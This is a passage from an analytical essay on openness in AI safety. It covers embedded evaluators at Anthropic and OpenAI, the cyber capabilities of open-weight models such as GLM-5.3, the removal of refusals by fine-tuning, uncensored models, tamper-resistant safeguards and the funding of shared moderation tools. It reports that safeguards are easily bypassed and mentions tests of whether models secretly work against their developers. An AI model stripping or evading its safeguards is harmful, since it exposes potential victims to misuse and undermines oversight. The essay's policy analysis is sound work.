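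The team's six members have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

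This is a big change from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

Inspectors with such access can influence public debate even when readers can't see all their evidence. METR's first major report from inside Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not how well its safeguards work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and the finding prompted calls for new regulation.

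METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could see rather little of it. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it is unrelated to preventing people from evading a safeguard.

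OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | It sets its own priorities, but only within the access OpenAI has agreed to |
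| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more, but Transluce can report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Apollo has six people and four months for its assessment. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the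 choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers say the programme falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

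Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, but a delay needs a fixed end. Anderson once gave a company nine months' notice of a flaw, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about which of them was to blame.

### What inspection leaves out

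Inspectors can see things that publishing a classifier would not reveal, such as how staff respond to an alarm during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have detected the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Publishing OpenAI's filters would not have revealed it either. For risks inside a laboratory, a few well-informed inspectors may be more useful than thousands of volunteers who can examine only what the company releases.

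Private inspections are a poor substitute for openness in other respects. Other researchers can't repeat an inspector's tests on evidence the company withholds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. AI companies also choose which inspectors to invite. Six specialists can check whether a rule works as the company intended, but they have no authority to decide for a support group or a school what the rule should be. None of the subjects OpenAI has announced covers how well its filters serve speakers of Tamil or Hindi.

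Above all, inspecting a safeguard doesn't let users repair it. GovTech could retrain Llama Guard to catch abuse in Singlish. If METR found that one of Anthropic's classifiers missed the same abuse, it could tell Anthropic and probably the public, but people in Singapore would have to wait for Anthropic to fix it.

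## Does publishing a model's weights make misuse easier?

GovTech could adapt Llama Guard because Meta had published its weights. Published weights also let people retrain a general model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. An attacker would gain little by retraining a small model like Llama Guard this way, but a highly capable model without its refusals can write malicious software or carry out much of an attack by itself. Opponents of open release argue that a developer who publishes the weights of a highly capable model permanently gives up almost every means of controlling its use.

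### What the developer gives up

A company that catches someone abusing a hosted model can close the account, study the records, tighten its filters or switch the model off. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's machine, because the developer never sees the requests and users can ignore a corrected version. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

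A model's weights retain the refusals it learned in training, but those refusals may have gaps, and fine-tuning can remove them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face's defenders used. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI used only prompts and left the trained refusals in place, so it regards these results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

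Someone who can't remove a model's refusals can download a copy from someone who has. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The count relies on uploaders' tags and doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

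Hugging Face's content policy bans models intended for breaking into systems or producing malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily intended for either. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently when Stokel-Walker asked.

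Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but thought it unhelpful to offer everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. This distinction is important for platforms such as Hugging Face, which can't stop people altering models in private but can decide whether to distribute the results.

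### A gap of months

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. AISI gave several open and closed models 70 hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to specialist with over ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

The models also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the network results because it used fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting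 off alarms.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to replace its vulnerable equipment and starts on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. If open models catch up after ten months, the hospital finishes with two months to spare. If they catch up after four to seven months, the hospital is exposed for one to four months.

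CAISI reached a similar estimate in July, judging GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. It also ran ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. A model is given each flaw and its official fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of milestones it reaches. CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

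| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% |

CAISI ran its capability tests on the closed models with their external filters switched off, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. An attacker might well prefer a weaker model without filters to a stronger one with working filters.

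Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though DeepSeek got less far than Opus 4.6. These prices are for hosted access, and someone who wants to avoid all monitoring needs expensive hardware. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects criminals to solve that problem by selling one another access to open models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords on black markets.

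### GLM-5.3

AISI cautioned in July that it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Anthropic tested the model and published a warning on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. When the model refused a request in simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker adds that a version with its restrictions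 removed complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the open model GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and the closed model Mythos Preview did so in 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference is small enough to be chance. On this test at least, an open model had caught up in less than five months with a closed one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

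Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open ones, but organisations that don't compete with Z.ai reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai built both versions on the same base model, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. Further training therefore appears to have produced most of the improvement within about two months, which is a reason to doubt that the gap will stay the same length.

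The security firm Irregular had more mixed results. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, but the model trailed the leading closed models.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai tried to protect the model with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can enforce the first two only where it runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but can choose whether to add screening and monitoring.

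### Documented harm

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. The charity said offenders could legally download the software and use it offline, with no chance of detection.

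Such tools remain easy to access. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of a larger group of tools had any moderation. The tests did not measure how many people had used the tools on real victims. Hosted services can fail in the same way. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, which the makers of an image model can't do once people have downloaded it.

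There is less evidence about hacking. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model, so this isn't clear evidence about open weights.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. By the end of the month he was reconsidering the risk. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described "Black October", a flood of disclosures of critical software flaws, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But Lambert also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Disclosing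 a flaw is different from exploiting it, and defenders using closed models also find flaws.

The lack of confirmed attacks using open models is only modestly reassuring, because such attacks would be hard to attribute even if they were common. Developers receive no records of how a downloaded model is used, and a victim who finds malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it.

### Attackers use closed models too

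The evidence on hosted models is better, and it shows plenty of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware when they had. The group also broke into a North African government agency and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

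Other cases involved criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. They also stole a victim's key for a hosted AI service, and one of them used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Closing an attacker's own accounts is less effective when the attacker can use someone else's account.

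Monitoring therefore didn't prevent serious damage, but it let Anthropic end the operations, improve its safeguards and warn the authorities. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger protections. But a company can report only the misuse it detects, so we can't tell from these cases what share of attackers it catches. A developer can't compile even this incomplete record for a model that attackers run themselves.

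### What does a release add?

If attackers already use closed models, only part of the harm they do with open ones is a result of openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues suggested a way to isolate that part in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as search engines. Their method has six steps:

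1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences prevent it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm that remains.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A criminal gang without its own specialist might want to exploit a newly repaired browser flaw before people install the update. Such gangs can already buy exploits or try to misuse a hosted model. Automatic updates, security software and the filters on hosted models stop many of them. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build such exploits and its safeguards were easy to bypass, which is evidence for the fourth step. Defenders can respond by getting repairs installed sooner. The main uncertainties are how many gangs would try and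 how often an exploit that works in a laboratory would work on a real victim.

Suppose 1,000 gangs try, and 40 of them would succeed without any open model.

| Situation | Gangs that succeed | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No open model | 40 | |
| Open model, defences unchanged | 100 | 60 |
| Open model, and faster updates halve the successes | 50 | 10 |
| Open model, but an earlier one had already raised the total to 90 | 100 | 10 |

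Forty of the 100 successful gangs would have succeeded without the release, so attributing all 100 successes to it overstates its effect. The method can also understate the effect of releases, as the last row shows. Six releases that each add 10 successes would raise the total from 40 to 100, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Governments need to compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the model before it.

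Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little research to judge the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. That was reasonable at the time, but the evidence on hacking ability is now much better. The tests of GLM-5.3 make it hard to argue that open models offer attackers little more than a search engine does. Researchers still lack good data on real attacks, so they can be more confident that the ability has spread than about how much harm has resulted.

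The narrower gap also reduces what a developer achieves by withholding a model. If a rival publishes a similar model four months later, withholding prevents only four months of unmonitored use. That may still be well worth doing if defenders use the time. There is less reason to keep a model closed for years after people can download equivalents, because releasing it would then add almost nothing to what they can already do.

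### Partial remedies

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so fine-tuning has less to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text related to biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to add the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times better than earlier safeguards, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could restore some of the missing ability.

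This approach suits biology better than hacking. A model can be useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a good programming assistant has to understand software flaws in order to fix them. Removing this knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

Another approach tries to make trained refusals resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes no more than random variation between training runs, could defeat the protection. Such a safeguard might discourage a casual user, but an attacker can keep trying on a private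 copy and needs to succeed only once.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and presented the release as an "open shield" for defenders. But it acknowledged in a post on X that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were released.

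Two weeks isn't long to repair that many flaws. Anthropic had given trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview in April without publishing its weights. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The defenders had more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

A delay does more good if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 units, but there is a 10% chance that the model has an unknown ability that would cause harm worth 150. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 150, or −5. Now suppose a short delay costs 1 unit, and testing detects the dangerous ability half the time. If the developer cancels whenever that happens, it publishes in 95% of cases and causes the harm in 5%:

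0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 − 1 = 1

The delay turns a bad decision into a slightly good one. If the developer would publish regardless of the results, the tests change nothing and the delay loses 1 unit, unless defenders use the time to prepare. The figures are invented, but they show why a promise to test has little value unless some result would stop the release.

Tiered release gives different people different levels of access, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for verified defenders do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts those programmes' lasting restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones. Tiers work only while the developer controls access. When Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence, people it had never vetted could get the model its partners had been testing.

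### Who should have to prove what?

Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, has argued for releasing models by default. On this view, governments should restrict a model only if they have evidence of a serious risk, because open models bring competition, research and independent scrutiny that society would lose if every developer had to seek permission. Restrictions also hurt small developers most, since they can't afford a long approval process. And a requirement to prove safety could last indefinitely, because nobody can prove that no one will ever misuse a general-purpose tool.

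David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view in 2024. He wanted a pause on new releases until developers met safety requirements and ensured that people couldn't easily remove the safeguards. The best reason for this position is that a developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld, but can't take back one it wrongly published. Waiting for documented harm also works badly when so little of the harm can be traced to a particular model.

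For highly capable models, Harris's condition is close to a ban because no known safeguard meets it. AISI accepts that no current approach guarantees safety, though it thinks a combination of measures could meaningfully reduce the risk. Release by default also has a weakness, because the weights may already be on thousands of machines by the time anyone has the evidence to justify a restriction.

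Developers could take a middle course by testing the most dangerous version of a model they can make. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that it still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could do. This comes closer to measuring the risk of a release than testing whether the standard version refuses harmful requests, although OpenAI both ran the test and decided what counted as acceptable. The test is useful because a model like GLM-5.3 might fail it.

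The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, recognises that open models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. It also warns that nobody can recall the models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent and trace. The report doesn't settle who should have to prove what. It predates GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the evidence of danger from hacking is now stronger than what the experts had.

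Some supporters of openness would accept a good deal of extra risk for the sake of other benefits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). That benefit could outweigh some additional misuse, but it doesn't show that openness reduces misuse.

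### How far does the objection reach?

The evidence about GLM-5.3 has little bearing on written policies and test results, which contain no model. It also has little bearing on small classifiers such as Iris Content Guard, which scores text but doesn't write any. Attackers can study a small classifier to get past it, but even a retrained copy would be of little use for attacking a hospital.

Bring-your-own-policy classifiers are a less obvious case. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from a general model that can write code, so publishing the classifier also meant publishing a general model. But anyone could already download the original model, gpt-oss, and OpenAI had trained the new version to apply policies, not to hack. Publishing it probably added almost no risk. The risk would be much higher if a company turned its best unreleased model into a classifier and published the weights. A company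 that wants to share its safety work can avoid this problem by training a smaller model for the purpose, as Mistral did with Shieldstral.

The objection applies fully when advocates ask for the weights of the most capable models. Hugging Face's defenders needed a capable model on their own machines. A developer could license private copies to vetted defenders without publishing the weights, but each copy would add to the risk of theft, and the developer would still choose who got one.

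## Does openness in practice give more people a say over safety?

A licence that lets anyone change a safety system is of little use to people who lack the money or skill to do so. If only a few well-funded groups can adapt open tools, openness makes the small set of rule-makers only slightly larger. That would fall short of Pistilli and Kaffee's aim, which is for safety systems to reflect the variety of people who live with them.

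### A model for a minority dialect

*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) describes a hypothetical organisation that builds a language model for a minority community's dialect. The organisation publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation, and lets anyone use, study, change and share them. It hopes that local developers, teachers and public bodies will adapt the model, and that the community will gain more control over its own technology.

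Openness here could mean the properties of the release (its published files and licence), an action those properties are supposed to allow (changing the model), or the effect the organisation wants (more autonomy for the community). The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI only by the actions people can take.

People may be unable to do what an open model's licence permits. Fine-tuning may require chips that they can't afford or that export controls keep out of their country. They may not know what "open source" means, and so not realise they can change the model. The organisation that released the model may also have trained it on someone else's dataset, whose owner keeps later versions private.

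Even people who adapt the model may not gain autonomy. A school might get it working, then need the original developers every time something breaks. Local law may restrict what a community can build, and experts may discuss the model only in languages people there don't read.

Suppose 1,000 local organisations could benefit from changing an open model. If 30% know they are allowed to, a fifth of those have the skill, half of those can pay for the computing, and a third of those can maintain the result, only ten end up with a model they control. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the obstacles as more separate than they are. Paris and Rismani stress that obstacles interact, so a grant for computing might achieve nothing if all the instructions are in a foreign language.

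If the model were a safety tool, those ten organisations would also be setting the rules for everyone who used their services.

Paris, AJung Moon and Jin Guo had earlier proposed in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) that definitions of openness should also name their intended effect. If that effect is outside audits of a system, for example, its developer has a direct incentive to make them happen. By that standard, advocates of open safety tools should count the communities that run their own rules, and would learn little from a licence or a download figure.

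### Who builds and downloads open models?

In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, including Kaffee, studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The table shows who developed the most popular models, weighted by downloads.

| Developer | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
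| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

This is evidence that openness lets more people take part, but much of their work has little to do with safety. Many individuals and online groups make add-ons for generating images in a particular artistic style. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

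Most people also work with small models. The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Shieldstral, the smallest of the classifiers that accept a user's own policy, is about seven times the 2025 median. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a few well-equipped users have moved to huge models while typical developers remain short of computing power. Some safety tools need little computing power, as GovTech showed with LionGuard 2.

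It is hard to tell where the new developers live, because 58% of downloads of models created in the last year of the study went to those from unaffiliated users and international groups. No African or Latin American country appears among the leading places of origin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that over 75% of the Hugging Face models that list a language list English, though many of those also support other languages.

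People who adapt open models also depend on very few original models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, up from 1% two years earlier, while 4% started from European developers' models. Thousands of people can therefore adapt models independently and still inherit the same weaknesses. Qwen3Guard belongs to the Qwen family and PolyGuard builds on it, and both performed poorly in Arabic and Hindi.

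The figures show wide participation in open AI, but they don't establish whether participation in safety is also wide. Neither study counted how many adaptations changed a safety rule or recorded whether the people subject to the rule had any part in changing it.

### Who pays for shared protection?

An open safety tool is a public good, which means that everyone can use it without paying and one user doesn't leave less for the others. Economists have long known that people tend to underfund such goods. Suppose a shared filter costs $60,000 a year to maintain and saves 1,000 small websites $200 each. Together they save $200,000, so the filter is worth maintaining. But no single site would spend $60,000 to save $200, and each has a reason to let the others pay.

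Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a non-profit that supports moderators on the fediverse, ran into this problem. The fediverse is a network of independently run social sites, such as Mastodon servers, that exchange posts. Volunteers run many of these sites, and in annual surveys they told IFTAS that they most needed help detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

IFTAS built a service that compared uploaded images with databases of known abuse images. According to IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025), the pilot ran for 26 weeks on eight sites with about 30,000 monthly active users. It checked 1.86 million files and led to 53 reports to the American clearing house for such material, covering 80 files, all of which showed real victims. The databases that child-protection hotlines maintain worked far better than commercial ones, which caused most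 of the false alarms.

The technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year, or about $2 for each active user in the pilot. Legal advice and human review cost far more, which helps explain IFTAS's planned budget of $1.2 million for 2025 and 2026. Its director, Jaz-Michael King, wrote in *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* that its appeals in 2024 had raised just under $10,000. It had applied for grants worth $300,000, but needed matching money to make proper use of them. Funders called the work vital but said it was "not aligned with our current funding goals". IFTAS was also willing to accept money from fewer and fewer companies.

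IFTAS gave itself until 28 February 2025 to find support. On 3 March, it announced that it was ending the detection service and four others (IFTAS, 2025). The newsletter Fediverse Report also attributed the closures to a lack of funding. IFTAS survived with a narrower role.

One of the five was FediCheck, which helped sites subscribe to lists of other sites to block. IFTAS published its code when it closed the service, so anyone can now run a copy. That is an advantage over Perspective, but publishing the code of the image-matching service would have achieved less, because a volunteer would still need access to the databases, a lawyer, and people able to look at extremely disturbing images. After the closure, IFTAS suggested that sites already using Cloudflare, a large internet company, consider its free scanning service as a replacement.

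ROOST launched in the same month that IFTAS made its last appeal, and announced more than $27 million in funding for its first four years from philanthropists and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. That is nearly $7 million a year, over five times the budget IFTAS couldn't raise. Donors will evidently pay for shared safety tools in some circumstances. ROOST builds software that large companies can also use, whereas IFTAS mostly ran services for volunteers who had no money.

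ROOST's users depend on its donors' goodwill, much as Perspective's users depended on Jigsaw's. If the donors stop giving, users keep the code but may lose the people who maintain it. Donors can also influence which tools get built first, even without interfering in how the tools work. A levy on large platforms or regular public funding would reduce the dependence on donors, though a government that pays for safety tools may want a say in what they block.

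### When adapting means removing

People can use the argument from diversity to remove protections as well as to adapt them. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes chatbots with their refusals removed, used it to defend removal in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Many open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and so picked up its refusals. Hartford described these models as broadly American in culture and progressive in politics. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, and he called for "composable alignment", in which each group adds its own values to a model that has none built in.

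Hartford accepted that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. But he also defended models without refusals on the grounds of ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." That argument would apply even if everyone shared the same values. A model without refusals satisfies its owner immediately, but Muslims and Christians, two of the groups he mentions, would still need somebody to write rules that reflect their beliefs and train a model to follow them.

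His practical point is that a group can't build its own values on top of someone else's. The example of SEA-Guard, a South-East Asian safety classifier, partly supports this. Its developers didn't start from existing open classifiers because the policies behind them were opaque and might bring in unknown biases. But they started from ordinary general-purpose models, not uncensored ones. López-Ávila and colleagues likewise taught Qwen3-8B a new rule on political persuasion without first removing its other refusals.

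Open-source licences don't distinguish between adapting a protection and removing it, and a developer can use the same fine-tuning methods for both. The distinction has to come from the reasons for openness. Pistilli and Kaffee want protections that users can "see, contest, or repair", and removing a protection defeats that aim because it leaves users with nothing to repair.

This suggests asking of any change whether a new rule replaces the old one, so that people can read it and object to it, and who is harmed if the new rule is wrong. A charity that lets its chatbot discuss safer drug doses, but keeps the refusals on weapons and child abuse, has adapted the model and can explain its policy to the people it serves. Someone who removes every refusal and gives the model to strangers has made a decision for potential victims who had no say. The diversity of people's values supports the charity's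 change much more than it supports releasing a model with no refusals.

Hartford's example of a novelist who writes about murder and torture falls between these cases. Violent stories usually carry little risk, and the novelist has good reason to want fewer refusals. A model that relaxes its rules on fiction would be enough, even if it still refused to help with real attacks.

### Rules that a state wrote

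Some developers train open models to follow a government's rules before releasing them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model under state constraints on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan.

*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or about 13%. Because the prompts were chosen for R1's tendency to censor them, this comparison exaggerates the general difference between the models. It still suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training.

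Open weights let people study these restrictions and undo some of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes one approach that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and another that found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both reportedly reduced political refusals while keeping most of the model's abilities. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a separate filter, and they can't change either one.

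This strongly supports the freedom to adapt models, but the same technique removes safeguards against violence. Whether people approve of the result depends on what they think of the original rule. A lower refusal rate also does not mean that the answers are fair. A model may answer every question about Taiwan and still favour one government's account, so researchers need to check the content of its answers as well as how often it refuses.

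The case also shows a problem with appeals to "community values", because a government can claim that its censorship expresses the values of its people, including those it prevents from disagreeing. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that whoever decides what is harmful or acceptable for an open model also sets the limits of debate. Openness helps people in other countries escape a state's rules, but a company that offered the retrained model to the public in China would still have to obey Chinese law.

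### Projects that wrote their own rules

Switzerland's Apertus is the most complete example of a public project that published its own values. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead it with the national supercomputing centre. They release the models' weights, data and code, along with a charter for how the models should behave. Xu, Turki and colleagues write in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that a deployer who disagrees with a principle "can see what to change, and retrain".

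The smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, went through a final stage of training on the charter:

1. The model answered a prompt on a sensitive subject.
2. A second model read the answer and the charter, then wrote advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. Training moved the first model towards the answers it would have given if it had seen that advice.

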